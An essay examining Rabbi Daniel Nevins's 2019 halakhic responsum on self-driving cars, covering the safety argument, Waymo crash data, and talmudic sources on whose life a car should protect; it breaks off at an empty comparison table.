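# Daniel Nevins on self-driving cars in Jewish law

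## The 2019 ruling and the safety of self-driving cars

Daniel Nevins is an American rabbi in Conservative Judaism, a movement that treats traditional Jewish law as binding but accepts that it develops over time. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), he asks how that law applies to machines that act without direct human supervision. Much of the paper concerns weapons, household appliances and robots in ritual, but several passages deal with self-driving cars, meaning cars that drive without a human controlling or monitoring them. He considers whether their safety is a reason to use them, whose life such a car should protect when it cannot avoid a death, and who is responsible for the damage it causes.

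Nevins was dean of the rabbinical school of the Jewish Theological Seminary, the Conservative movement's academy in New York, and later headed a Jewish school in New Jersey. He has sat on the movement's law committee since 1999. New North London Synagogue, a large congregation of the Masorti movement (the British counterpart of Conservative Judaism), elected him its senior rabbi from July 2026, according to *Don't Delegate Your Soul* (2026), a notice from the synagogue Or Zarua for a lecture he gave that January. His 2024 book, "Torah and Technology: Circuits, Cells, and the Sacred Path", has a chapter on artificial intelligence and autonomous machines.

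### What kind of ruling it is

The Hebrew word for Jewish religious law is halakha, and the adjective is halakhic. Halakha starts from the commandments in the Torah, the five books of Moses. Around 200 CE, rabbis in Roman Palestine compiled the Mishnah, a collection of rulings and disputes. The Talmud records later rabbis' arguments over the Mishnah, and the more influential of its two versions took shape in Babylonia over the next several centuries. Medieval and early modern rabbis drew rulings from those arguments and compiled them into codes. Rabbis still apply all these texts by answering questions, and a responsum is a written answer with the reasons for it.

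Nevins thinks "Jewish law" is too narrow a translation of halakha. On his website he describes it as "a devotional form of walking with God", and he told the Jewish Standard, in a profile titled *Torah and Technology*, that it includes kindness, honesty and piety as well as keeping order. This affects what he can mean by calling something mandatory. Police and courts rarely enforce halakhic rulings, even in Israel, so a duty to use a safer car would bind observant Jews by conscience, and other people would have to be persuaded to follow it.

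The Committee on Jewish Law and Standards, the law committee of the Conservative rabbis' association, approved the responsum on June 19, 2019. Eighteen members, including Nevins, voted for it, and nobody opposed it or abstained. Conservative rabbis may rely on an approved responsum but do not have to follow it, since each rabbi remains the authority for his or her own congregation and the committee can approve more than one answer to the same question. In May 2020 it approved two papers on rationing medical care in the pandemic, one by Nevins and one by Rabbi Elliot Dorff, who had taken different approaches. The ruling on machines is not one of the few formal "standards" that bind every member of the association.

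Nevins asked three questions. Are Jews liable under halakha for what machines do on their behalf, for example on the Sabbath? Should designers build ethical principles from halakha into autonomous systems for transport, medicine and war, and let those systems make life-or-death decisions? Could a robot perform a religious commandment, or count as a person or even a Jew?

Nevins's answer to the Sabbath question covers rides in self-driving cars. He rules that a Jew should not ask a smart machine to do forbidden labor on the Sabbath, but he places this under the mildest kind of rabbinic ban, which gives way to illness, frailty, human dignity or the needs of a commandment. A ride that the passenger arranged before the Sabbath is acceptable even without such a reason, so long as it does not undermine the character of the day. Rabbi Pamela Barmash voted for the responsum, but in her *Concurrence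 to Rabbi Daniel Nevins* (2019) she preferred to start from the verse in Deuteronomy that gives servants Sabbath rest too, and from the long history of Jews relying on non-Jewish workers on the Sabbath.

### "Arguably mandatory"

Nevins makes the argument from safety early in the responsum, in a survey of machine ethics. He writes that driver error causes 90% of road deaths in the United States, which numbered 37,461 in 2016, and he attributes these errors to drink, drowsiness, distraction, rage and poor judgment. A machine does not drink, doze off or lose its temper, though it may fail in other ways. If engineers can reduce those failures below the human level, self-driving cars will kill fewer people than human drivers would, and someone who can choose between the two will have a serious reason to let the machine drive.

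Nevins writes that autonomous systems, once engineers have improved them, might show more "moral consistency" than people do, and that using them would then be "not only permissible but arguably mandatory". He says this in a passage about weapons, after asking whether an armed robot could tell a child holding an ice cream cone from a soldier pointing a pistol, and before discussing how badly humans behave in war. The argument extends to cars through a footnote, where he credits it to Yoni Brafman of the Jewish Theological Seminary and adds that it applies equally outside the military.

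Applying the argument to cars instead of weapons changes it more than the footnote indicates. The fear with soldiers is that they will commit atrocities, so "moral consistency" is the right standard for their replacements. But most drivers who kill someone mean no harm. Self-driving cars could be "mandatory" only if they crashed less than human drivers, so the premise is statistical.

Nevins never returns to the thought. None of his final rulings requires or recommends that anyone buy, ride in or license a self-driving car. He comes closest when he remarks that autonomous systems may help people avoid common failures, but he immediately demands that humans supervise them, which is hard to reconcile with a car that nobody is watching. In his short account of the responsum in *Artificial Intelligence*, Nevins writes of "valuable assistance" to human decisions and mentions no duty to accept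 it.

To rule that people must use self-driving cars because they are statistically safer, a rabbi would need a halakhic duty that makes the safer choice obligatory. One candidate is the duty to save life. Leviticus forbids standing by while a neighbor's blood is shed, and saving a life overrides nearly every other commandment. Nevins mentions the Leviticus ban when he discusses the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto one. He also treats saving life as the only ground for breaking the Torah's own Sabbath prohibitions, but he applies neither idea to the choice between a human driver and a machine.

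The other candidate is the duty to remove hazards. Deuteronomy tells anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof to prevent falls, and the later codes extend this to other dangers to life. This duty seems the better fit, because the duty to rescue is clearest when a particular person is drowning in front of you, while the risk from a car is spread over many strangers and many years. A parapet guards against a similar risk, since a fall from any given roof will probably never happen. On this reading, a person who insists on driving when a safer self-driving car is available has failed to remove a hazard.

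One objection to the hazard argument is that halakha does not forbid every avoidable risk. The Talmud tolerates some dangers that people commonly accept, citing the psalm "the Lord protects the simple", and rabbis who permit driving today know that it kills. But that leniency is easiest to defend for people who endanger only themselves, and a driver also endangers pedestrians and people in other cars. The hazard argument therefore has some force, but it supports a strong recommendation to use self-driving cars more readily than a ban on human driving. Even that recommendation would depend on the price and availability of self-driving rides and on how much safer they are.

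Rabbi Michael Abraham, an Israeli writer on Talmud and philosophy, goes further than Nevins on the practical point. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, he calls resistance to autonomous cars a phobia that causes tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths worldwide. He argues that people dread a machine making a morally wrong decision and forget how many people human drivers kill in the meantime. A programmer can correct faulty software almost at once after an accident, while human drivers go on repeating the same mistakes. Abraham argues from ethics and consequences and invokes no commandment to ride in the cars. His argument is therefore more urgent than Nevins's "arguably", but it doesn't supply the halakhic step missing from Nevins's.

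### What the crash records show

When Nevins wrote his ruling, the safety of self-driving cars was still a prediction. He noted that Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had claimed 10 million autonomous miles by October 2018, and that most automated vehicles on American roads still operated in an assist mode. Waymo now publishes a regularly updated comparison of its cars with human drivers. Through June 2026, it covers 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

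| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The top row represents about three crashes where average human drivers would have had about 58. There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The gap in injury crashes has stayed much the same as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Kusano and colleagues found an 80% reduction over only 7.1 million miles.

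The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers weight it toward the districts where the company's cars drive most. They raise the human figure for injury crashes of any severity to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police. They make no such correction for serious crashes, which if anything favors the human drivers. They cannot adjust for time of day, and the cities involved get no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold on rural or snowy roads.

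All of this is Waymo's account of its own product. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, published an outside check in July 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they found 68% fewer such crashes than among human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which is very close to Waymo's own injury figure. There were 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

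The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company discloses its driverless mileage. The evidence therefore supports a claim about one company's cars in a handful of cities. A rabbi who ruled on self-driving cars in general would be going well beyond that evidence.

The record is weakest on deaths, which are the subject of Nevins's argument. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. Dividing the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2022 by the 37,461 deaths of 2016 gives a human rate of roughly one death per 85 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even a record with no deaths would only just pass the usual statistical test for a real difference. City streets also differ from the national average. Cars with far fewer serious crashes can reasonably be expected to kill fewer people too, but this remains an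 inference.

The benchmark is also an average over all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so a sober, attentive person would gain less from giving up the wheel than the table suggests. Nobody knows how much less, because no one records how many miles people drive drunk or exhausted. Comparing against newer cars narrows the gap slightly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in latest-generation vehicles and 92% fewer than for human drivers overall. The newer-car comparison still includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

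Abraham's belief that autonomous cars are already "orders of magnitude safer" than human drivers overstates the difference in Waymo's figures. In those figures, human drivers have about six times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars and about twenty times as many serious ones.

Nevins's 90% figure deserves less weight than any of this. His footnote gives the federal count of deaths and the share involving alcohol, almost a third, but no source for the 90%. Such figures usually come from a federal survey of crashes from 2005 to 2007, in which investigators assigned the "critical reason", the last failure before the collision, to the driver in 94% of cases. The agency warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash. A badly designed junction or a road that encourages speed may contribute to a driver's final mistake.

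Even an accurate percentage would measure how often humans fail, not how many crashes self-driving cars would prevent, because the cars also make mistakes and share the road with human drivers. Waymo, which counts crashes regardless of fault, reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The safety argument is stronger when it is based on measured crash rates, and it no longer has to rely on the 90% figure.

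### Has a car had to choose?

Nevins observed in 2019 that autonomous vehicles had caused several well-publicized fatal accidents, but none in which the car had to choose between two potential victims. The crash statistics published since then don't show whether this is still true in 2026. Waymo sorts its crashes by type (intersection, pedestrian, single vehicle and so on) and by the worst injury anyone suffered. Neither label shows whether the car could have taken another path, or who was in that path.

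Waymo's cars had about three crashes causing serious injury or death in 271 million miles, so few dilemmas can have ended that badly. But that count leaves out choices that ended in minor injuries, such as bruises, and anything that happened to the cars of companies that publish less. To settle the question, someone would have to reconstruct individual crashes from the cars' recordings.

Nevins wondered whether the worry was necessary, since hardly anyone trains human drivers to rank lives. He still proposed a three-step rule under which the car should first try to avoid danger to everyone, then spare people before property, and then protect its own occupants.

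## Whether the car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian

Nevins asks what a car should do when it can avoid a pedestrian only by steering into an object and risking its occupants' lives. He then turns to a talmudic dispute about two travelers and one canteen, the source of the priority given to a car's own occupants.

### One canteen, two travelers

The dispute is in tractate Bava Metzia 62a. Two people are walking far from any settlement, and one has a canteen. If they share the water, both will die. If one drinks it all, that person can reach safety. Ben Petora taught that both should drink and die, so that neither has to watch the other's death. Rabbi Akiva disagreed, citing the words "let him live by your side" in Leviticus. He took them to mean that your life comes before your companion's, so the person with the canteen may drink.

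Neither Ben Petora nor Akiva argues that one death is better than two, although Nevins points out that the Talmud could have made that argument. He reads Ben Petora as asking what kind of person would take the water and leave a friend to die. In Nevins's reading, Akiva finds a rule in the Torah that permits and even requires what would otherwise look selfish.

The legal scholar Westreich explains in *One Life for Another in the Holocaust* (2000) that the law follows Akiva, but how far Akiva's rule goes is uncertain. It may forbid people to risk their lives for others at all, or it may only excuse them from accepting certain death, leaving a duty to accept some danger. Westreich thinks the text cannot settle this. The difference matters for a car because a swerve usually brings only a chance of death. He also reports a suggestion that Ben Petora had in mind companions on a shared mission who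 depended on each other. If so, even Ben Petora might not ask a passenger to die for a stranger in the road.

Westreich compares the rabbis with two philosophers who ranked the people in danger. Al-Razi, writing in Arabic in the tenth century, would have given the water to whichever traveler was more useful to mankind. The Greek Hecaton imagined two wise men clinging to one plank after a shipwreck and wanted the less valuable man to let go. Akiva and Ben Petora did not consider personal worth. Nevins likewise objects to a car that would hit whichever vehicle was cheapest or had the poorest occupants.

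Rabbi Samuel Edels, a commentator born in 1555 and known as the Maharsha, limited Akiva's rule to a canteen that belongs to one of the travelers. He thought that if they owned it jointly, Akiva would agree with Ben Petora that both should drink. Nevins is not convinced, because Akiva might presume that the person holding the canteen owns it. He cites three rulings in the Mishnah where Akiva leaves disputed property with whoever has it, while Rabbi Tarfon divides it.

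That reply works only when ownership is in doubt. Edels was describing a canteen that clearly belongs to both travelers, and holding it does not take away the companion's half. Edels's limit also makes Akiva's rule harder to apply to traffic. The passenger may own the car, with its airbags and steel frame, but both people need a safe stretch of road, and a public street belongs to neither of them, so the passenger and pedestrian are more like Hecaton's two men on the plank than a traveler with his own water.

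### "Whose blood is redder"

The opposing text is in tractate Pesachim 25b. A man told the Babylonian sage Rava that the lord of his town had threatened to kill him unless he killed a certain person. Rava answered that the man must let the lord kill him. He asked, "Why do you think that your blood is redder than his?" and added that perhaps the other man's blood was redder. The Talmud treats this as plain logic and cites no verse. Later authorities made it a fixed rule that no one may kill one person to save another, though Jewish law does allow killing an attacker in self-defense.

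Nevins applies both texts to a case in which a car is about to hit a pedestrian and can avoid him only by turning into a hazard that could kill its passenger. If the car's designers follow Akiva, it protects the passenger and the pedestrian dies. If they follow Rava, it turns away, even if that kills the passenger and wrecks the car.

Akiva's answer assumes, as Nevins notes, that the car puts its occupant first. Akiva told a person what he could do to save himself, but a car has no life to save. Nevins raises this objection too, but he thinks writing a rule into software could help people follow it more reliably in a crisis.

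### Work cards and water channels

The two rulings conflict only if keeping the water counts as killing. To reconcile them, Nevins draws on Rabbi Ephraim Oshry, who decided questions of Jewish law in the Kovno ghetto in Lithuania during the Second World War. Oshry held that a person may preserve his own life even if this passively endangers someone else, but may not actively kill. Akiva's traveler only keeps his water, whereas the man who came to Rava would have had to commit murder. Nevins concedes that Ben Petora could call keeping the water killing too, since it shortens the companion's life.

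Such precedents are rare. Westreich found almost no evidence that rabbis weighed one life against another during the Holocaust, although people faced that choice constantly. Oshry's case began on September 15, 1941, when the German supervisor of the ghetto gave its Jewish council 5,000 white cards for workers and their families. Only people with cards could stay. The ghetto held about 30,000 people, including about 10,000 workers and family members. Nevins writes that Oshry's reasoning justified the officials in distributing the cards, even though this made the deaths of those left out more likely.

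Oshry also considered whether a worker could seize a card for himself, as some of the strongest had done. The blogger Yitzhak, in *Hunted Bears, Cantonists and Nazi Victims*, quotes Irving Rosenbaum's account of the argument. Under one precedent, a prisoner may escape even though his captors will arrest someone else in his place. Oshry did not think this covered the worker, because an escaping prisoner does not directly cause the other man's death, while a worker who takes a card does. Akiva's traveler only refrains from giving water, so Oshry thought it quite possible that Akiva would agree with Ben Petora here and forbid the worker to take the card. The same objection may apply to a car that drives into a pedestrian to save its passenger, since that is hard to describe as passive.

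Oshry found further support in a note by Rabbi Moses Isserles (the Rema), a sixteenth-century Polish authority, to the Shulchan Arukh, the standard code of Jewish law. The note, at Choshen Mishpat 388:2, permits a person who sees harm coming to save himself even if the harm then reaches someone else. Nevins translates the harm as "injury", which suggests a wounded body, but the Hebrew word, nezek, is the general legal term for damage, and the passage around it is about money. All Daf's study guide *One Who Was Moser to Save Himself* shows that the passage is about when informers must pay for the loss after revealing another person's wine, straw or money to an extortioner.

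Yitzhak traces the note to a ruling about floodwater in the Jerusalem Talmud. A farmer who sees water heading for his field may divert it elsewhere, but not once it has entered. Isserles left out that limit, and at least one later rabbi inferred that he rejected it, though most authorities accept it. A later code, the Kitzur Shulchan Arukh, includes both parts of the ruling, and the translation in All Daf's *1,209. Causing Damage* uses the phrase "financial damage".

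Being allowed to shift a financial loss onto someone else doesn't mean being allowed to shift a death. The farmer's neighbor can replant, and money can make up for much of what he lost. According to a lesson from Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli religious academy, saving a life overrides the ban on damaging property, but Rava's argument about whose blood is redder rules out killing to save a life.

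Later rabbis applied the same reasoning to people, which gives Nevins some support. Yitzhak cites Rabbi Joseph ibn Lev, who held that a Jew with influence at court could use it to keep someone out of forced royal service, even if officials then took another man, as long as they had not already chosen the one he wanted to save. Rabbi Samuel Landau took the same approach to a government draft and saw that it matched Isserles's note. In both cases, the officials seize the replacement. Yitzhak concludes that the law permits this kind of evasion before the harm has arrived, but forbids directly harming another person to save oneself.

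Landau also noticed that Isserles speaks of a man saving himself, which does not prove that others may do it for him. He found permission for that in ibn Lev's ruling. The same question arises with a self-driving car, since the people who decide whom it will protect are usually not its passengers.

### The three-step rule in four collisions

Nevins thinks that Isserles's note, as Oshry used it, balances Akiva and Rava. He goes on to suggest how a "halakhic algorithm" might work:

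1. If there is a risk of collision, the car should give priority to avoiding danger to everyone in the area, by swerving, slowing down or speeding up as necessary.
2. If a collision is unavoidable, the priority should be to avoid death or severe injury to people. The car should swerve to miss a pedestrian or a passenger vehicle, even at the risk of damaging property.
3. If a risk of death is unavoidable, each car should give priority to the lives of its own occupants. It should not swerve off the road into danger to avoid a pedestrian on the roadway unless its passengers face little risk of dying. It should still take every available measure to reduce the danger to the pedestrian, such as slowing down or switching lanes, while protecting the passengers.

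Nevins writes that the car should give every priority to sparing life and "never intentionally" kill a person, even if its passenger then dies in an accident.

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a mountain road too close for the car to stop, with a rock wall on one side and a drop on the other. If the car can miss the pedestrian by scraping along the wall without seriously hurting anyone, it should do so, even if that damages the car. If the car can miss the pedestrian only by going over the edge, it should stay on the road and brake as hard as it can, even though the pedestrian may die.

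The answer changes if the drop is only into a shallow ditch. Nevins makes his exception depend on the passengers' risk of dying, so they may have to accept a broken arm to save the pedestrian's life. He gives no figure for "little risk". A one-in-a-million chance of death would surely qualify and an even chance would not, but an engineer would have to set a threshold between those. By asking passengers to accept any risk, Nevins in effect adopts the milder reading of Akiva, which doesn't require people to die for others but may require them to take a small risk.

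Suppose a truck has stopped across the lane. Hitting it would probably kill the passenger, and the only way around it is along a shoulder where a pedestrian is standing. Under Nevins's three-step rule, the car should put its occupants first because every option carries a risk of death, so it should take the shoulder. But in the sentence before the rule, Nevins forbids the car to kill intentionally, even to save its passenger, which would mean staying in the lane and hitting the truck. Rava's ruling supports staying in the lane, since the man who consulted him could also survive only by killing someone who was no threat to him. Nevins never says whether the rule or the prohibition should prevail.

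Stressing the word "intentionally" might not remove the conflict. Rava's reason was that no one can know his own life is worth more, and that holds whether the other person's death is the means of escape or only a foreseen result. The pedestrian's death is only foreseen, since the car turns to escape the truck and would escape just as well if the pedestrian jumped clear. In Rava's case the death was the means of escape, because the town lord would spare the man only if he killed the victim.

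A better solution is to have the ban on killing limit the whole rule, so that the car could favor its occupants only when choosing among maneuvers that do not send it into someone outside its path. The case would be less clear if the person on the shoulder were far enough away to have a good chance of escaping, because Nevins accepts self-rescue that puts other lives at risk.

Another problem arises when two self-driving cars meet head-on on a one-lane mountain road, with one person in each and too little room to stop. A collision would kill both people, but if one car drove over the edge, only its passenger would die. Neither car can protect its own passenger by going over, so under Akiva's priority both stay on the road and both people die. Nevins objected that Ben Petora's ruling causes the greatest possible number of deaths. Here Akiva's priority does the same, because each car applies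 it separately. The canteen story avoids this result because only one traveler has the water.

If leaving the road were dangerous but less deadly than the crash, each passenger would be safest if the other car gave way. The three-step rule doesn't settle which car should give way. Manufacturers could agree on a convention, such as having the car going downhill yield, and let the cars exchange signals, but Nevins doesn't propose this.

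An empty robotaxi is the easiest of these cases because the vehicle is only property. If it meets the pedestrian on the mountain road, it should drive over the edge, provided nobody is below. It should also hit the stopped truck rather than the person on the shoulder, if the crash would not seriously endanger anyone in the truck. A pedestrian's survival could therefore depend on whether someone is in the car, which he may be unable to see. If an empty car could avoid one pedestrian only by hitting another, a priority for occupants would not determine which way it should go.

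### Is staying in the lane an omission?

The traveler who keeps his water did not create the danger to his companion, who would die of thirst even if the two had never met. The pedestrian, however, is in danger only because of the passenger's own car. In his discussion of damages, Nevins notes that a person who shoots an arrow is fully responsible for the damage it does after leaving his control. A passenger has less control over a self-driving car than an archer has over his aim, but the comparison shows that doing nothing at the last moment does not make the whole event an omission.

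Software makes the distinction even harder to draw. A human driver may freeze, but a self-driving car keeps calculating its path, and going straight requires a command just as turning does. An engineer who programs the car to stay in its lane in such a situation has decided what it will do to the pedestrian.

The best reply for Nevins is that steering over the edge is also an act, and it kills the passenger. Rava told the threatened man to let the lord kill him. He did not tell him to kill himself, and certainly did not tell a third party to kill him for someone else's sake. The passenger's blood is as red as the pedestrian's, so a car that drives its passenger to his death may break the same rule. When someone is likely to die either way, the car can reasonably brake and stay on the course it was already lawfully following. The important question is then whether it redirects the danger toward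 someone who was not in its path, as the farmer is forbidden to do with water that has already entered his field.

This reply defends Nevins's answer for the pedestrian on the mountain road, but for a different reason. The car stays on the road because it may not redirect a death, rather than because of Akiva's rule that your life comes first. For the same reason, the car may not swerve onto the shoulder to escape the truck, so the passenger there loses the protection that the three-step rule seems to give. The defense is also weaker when the car itself caused the danger, for instance by going too fast or drifting onto a sidewalk, because it then has no lawful course to follow.

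Nevins still presented the matter as a question in 2024. Describing his new book to the Jewish Standard, he imagined a car that must swerve and harm either you or someone else. He asked whether it should follow Akiva or the sage, named in the newspaper as "Rabba", who asked why you think your blood is redder. He did not choose between them, but he was listing the questions that his chapter on artificial intelligence takes up, so the interview doesn't show that he had abandoned the three-step rule.

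## One life against many, and choices programmed in advance

Akiva's traveler and the man who came to Rava each had to weigh his own life against one other person's. A self-driving car may also encounter several people in the road and be able to avoid them only by swerving toward someone standing alone. Nevins introduces such choices through the trolley problem.

### The trolley and the tram

Nevins begins with the summer of 1944, when Germany was firing V-1 missiles at London. Most fell south of the center, and British intelligence tried to convince the Germans that they were hitting the center. The deception put people in the south in greater danger, and the missiles damaged some 57,000 homes in Croydon alone. About 6,000 people died, but defenders of the deception claimed that it had spared as many as 10,000 others.

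He then describes a runaway trolley heading for five people on the track. A bystander can throw a switch and send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In a variant, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large person in front of it. Nevins reports that in many surveys 90% of people would throw the switch but only 10% would push, although both acts kill one person to save five.

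One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. It can permit an act that saves lives even if someone will foreseeably die, as long as the death is not the means of saving the others. Throwing the switch would still save the others if the person on the spur escaped, but pushing the large person works only if the body stops the trolley. Nevins doubts that this is why people answer as they do. He cites brain research in which the thought of pushing someone set off a stronger emotional response, and he suspects that people often find the principle afterward. That may be true of the surveys, but a distinction can be sound even if most people who act on it have never thought about it.

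Nevins credits the puzzle to the British philosopher Philippa Foot, but his version differs from hers. *Rabbi Reiss on Self-Driving Cars*, a source sheet on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, reproduces her 1967 passage. In it, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. There are no missiles and no bystander. Foot compared the driver with a judge who could calm a murderous mob by framing an innocent man, and asked why we approve of the driver and not the judge. The American philosopher Judith Thomson added the large man in 1976 and the bystander at the switch in 1985.

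The change matters for cars because a self-driving car is closer to Foot's driver than to the bystander. According to teaching notes from the University of Colorado, such a car is about to do harm whichever way it goes. The driver will run over five people if he does nothing, so he is choosing between killing five and killing one. The bystander is choosing between letting five die and killing one, which makes the killing harder to justify. Thomson herself decided in 2008 that the bystander may not turn the trolley, though she still thought the driver could. Philosophers still dispute whether trolley cases are a useful guide to real crashes, as Nyholm (2023) recounts in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*.

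### A rule without numbers

Nevins's three-step rule does not mention how many people are in danger. Its last step, which has each car protect its own occupants, refers to "a pedestrian", and he does not say whether five pedestrians would change the answer. Under a literal reading of the rule, a car with one passenger would stay on the mountain road and hit all five, because going over the edge would kill the passenger.

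The rule helps even less if the car can spare the five by swerving into one person on the sidewalk, with no danger to anyone inside. The second step tells the car to avoid death or severe injury, but Nevins does not conclude from this, as an engineer might, that the car should minimize deaths, and elsewhere he leans against that view. From the ban on killing one person to save another, he infers that Jewish law seems to reject judging acts only by their results. But he also objects that a car that could never intentionally kill an innocent person might drive into a group rather than swerve toward one person, which would maximize the risk for everyone present.

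Nevins comes closest to a ruling on whether one life may be sacrificed to save many in a footnote about the Tosefta, a collection of early rabbinic teachings that parallels the Mishnah. In Terumot 7:20, attackers threaten to kill everyone in a group unless it gives them one person to kill. The group must refuse, but if the attackers specify whom they want, it may surrender him. As Nevins reads him, Rabbi Judah goes further and allows the group to sacrifice one person if all are in danger. Nevins thinks this approaches a utilitarian calculation but could also be a form of self-defense.

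Later rabbis disagreed about when a named victim could be handed over. According to Sefaria's *What would Waymo do?*, Rabbi Yohanan thought it enough that the attackers had chosen him, while Resh Lakish required that he also be liable to death, like Sheba son of Bichri, a rebel against King David whose head the people of a besieged town threw over the wall. Maimonides, who codified Jewish law in the twelfth century, took the stricter view and added that one should not advise people to hand over even a guilty man.

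The exception therefore gives little support for turning a car toward a person on the sidewalk. Nobody has demanded that person's death, and he has committed no crime. He also has more to lose than the besieged victim, because he is safe unless the car turns, while the victim will probably die with the others if the group refuses.

Rabbi Michael Abraham thinks the siege is the wrong precedent. In *Dilemmas in Matters of Human Life*, he points out that Maimonides put the ruling among the foundations of the Torah and not with the laws of murder and saving life. He reads it as a rule about sanctifying God's name, under which a community does not give in to terror by handing over one of its own. This would explain why the group must refuse even though refusing saves nobody. In a private emergency, such as conjoined twins who will both die unless surgeons separate them, he finds it "outrageous"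 to let both die. He acknowledges that most authorities apply the ban to the twins too.

### The arrow

A closer precedent, which Nevins does not discuss, comes from Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1953), an authority in Bnei Brak, Israel, usually called the Hazon Ish after his books. He imagined an arrow flying toward a crowd. Someone can deflect it, but it will then kill one person who had been in no danger. The Hazon Ish died 14 years before Foot published her tram example, and *When the Arrow Came before the Trolley* (2018) traces such conflicts through Jewish literature over a much longer period.

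The Hazon Ish suggested that deflecting the arrow might be permissible. He reasoned that handing someone to besiegers is a cruel act of murder that happens to save the others, while deflecting an arrow is by its nature an act of rescue, and the death is a side effect. This reasoning is close to the doctrine of double effect. He then hesitated, because the person who deflects the arrow kills directly, while the besieged group only delivers its victim to the killers.

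Abraham also points out that if only the nature of the act mattered, deflecting an arrow from one person toward ten would count as a rescue too. He is not willing to call it one, so he already considers the number of people at risk when deciding what a rescue is.

Rabbi Eliezer Waldenberg, a Jerusalem authority known as the Tzitz Eliezer, after the title of his responsa, rejected even the tentative permission. The Orthodox rabbi Jachter explains in *Self Driving Cars* that Waldenberg held that a person must remain passive whether the choice is one against one or one against many. Waldenberg thought the arrow case was exactly like that of a car heading for a group when the driver could turn and hit someone else. In his view, a human driver must let the car go on and kill the group.

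### Deciding before anyone is in danger

J. David Bleich, an Orthodox scholar of Jewish law, published *Autonomous Automobiles and the Trolley Problem* in the same summer as Nevins's ruling. Bleich (2019) imagines a heavy truck veering toward a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving into an elderly pedestrian.

Bleich first considers a human driver, who differs from a bystander because he set the car moving. Bleich compares the driver to someone who puts several pots of water on a fire on the Sabbath. Each pot that heats through is a separate offense, so the cook must remove as many as he can. The driver has a similar reason to reduce the number of people he kills. But Bleich doubts that the cook may push the pots off with another full pot that will then heat in their place, and for the same reason the driver must stay passive rather than kill someone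 new. Citing a medieval commentary on the Talmud, Bleich adds that the driver is not culpable for the deaths, because the law kept him from preventing them.

Jachter objects that the commentary explains a possibility the Talmud goes on to reject, and that a Sabbath rule may not apply to murder. Another Orthodox authority, Rabbi Reiss, thinks that a driver who created the danger may have to reduce the number of deaths. Foot's distinction between driver and bystander would then have a place in halakha.

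Bleich reaches the opposite conclusion for a programmer, who sets no car in motion and is trying to rescue people from an accident that has not happened. He relies on the ruling behind Isserles's note, which lets a farmer fence off his field before the water arrives. Similarly, townspeople may pay to keep soldiers out of their town, but once the soldiers are inside, no householder may pay to avoid housing them, since the burden would fall on a neighbor. Programming comes before the danger, so Bleich counts it as rescue and allows designers to have cars save the greater number.

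Abraham once held a similar view. In the 2018 exchange *Hello Rabbi Michael*, he wrote that it makes sense to program a car to save as many lives as possible. If that involved a transgression, he argued, the car would be the offender and the programmer only an indirect cause. In his later lecture he concludes that the gap in time is "not relevant". A programmer who writes an instruction for this specific situation is making the driver's decision early, so he should do whatever the driver ought to do. Abraham leans toward saving the ten in either case, but admits that he cannot justify it very well.

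Reiss has the best objection to Bleich's analogy. Jachter (2021) reports Reiss's example of a farmer who, on a dry day, builds a system to divert any water that enters his field into his neighbor's. The system will do automatically what the farmer may not do by hand. An instruction to turn toward one person whenever five are ahead works in the same way. Unlike a fence, which keeps danger out, it redirects danger that has already arrived toward somebody else. Reiss also doubts that a rule about property can be used to decide who lives.

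Rabbi Yosef Sprung and his colleagues at an Israeli institute for halakha and technology make an argument that does not depend on the fence. They say a programmer sees only a "statistical man" and tries to improve everyone's chances. Suppose six people know that five of them will be in the road and one on the sidewalk, but not who will be where. Each has a five-in-six chance of dying if the car goes straight and a one-in-six chance if it turns, so all six have reason to want it to turn.

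Real pedestrians do not all face the same risk. Someone who usually walks alone on the sidewalk would bear more of it, and might object to dying for five people who had stepped into the road illegally. Even better odds for everyone would not be enough to justify the programming. A policy of killing one healthy patient at random to provide organs for five others might also improve everyone's chances, and Jachter uses such a transplant to show why halakha forbids killing one to save many. Sprung's group can answer that the patient's death is the means of saving the others, while the pedestrian's is a side effect. Their argument therefore still depends on the Hazon Ish's idea of rescue, which he was unsure about. They make a reasonable case for programming cars to save more people, but deciding in advance does not justify it by itself.

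### How the answer would change

Bleich's argument would fill the gap in Nevins's rule about people outside the car, but it would not require the car to sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of people. Bleich imagines a car on a cliff road that meets a bus coming around a bend in the car's lane. The car's owner may demand that it protect him, even if the bus is full, because his life comes first.

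| Situation | Human driver, according to Bleich | Three-step rule of Nevins | Programmed car, according to Bleich |
|---|---|---|---|
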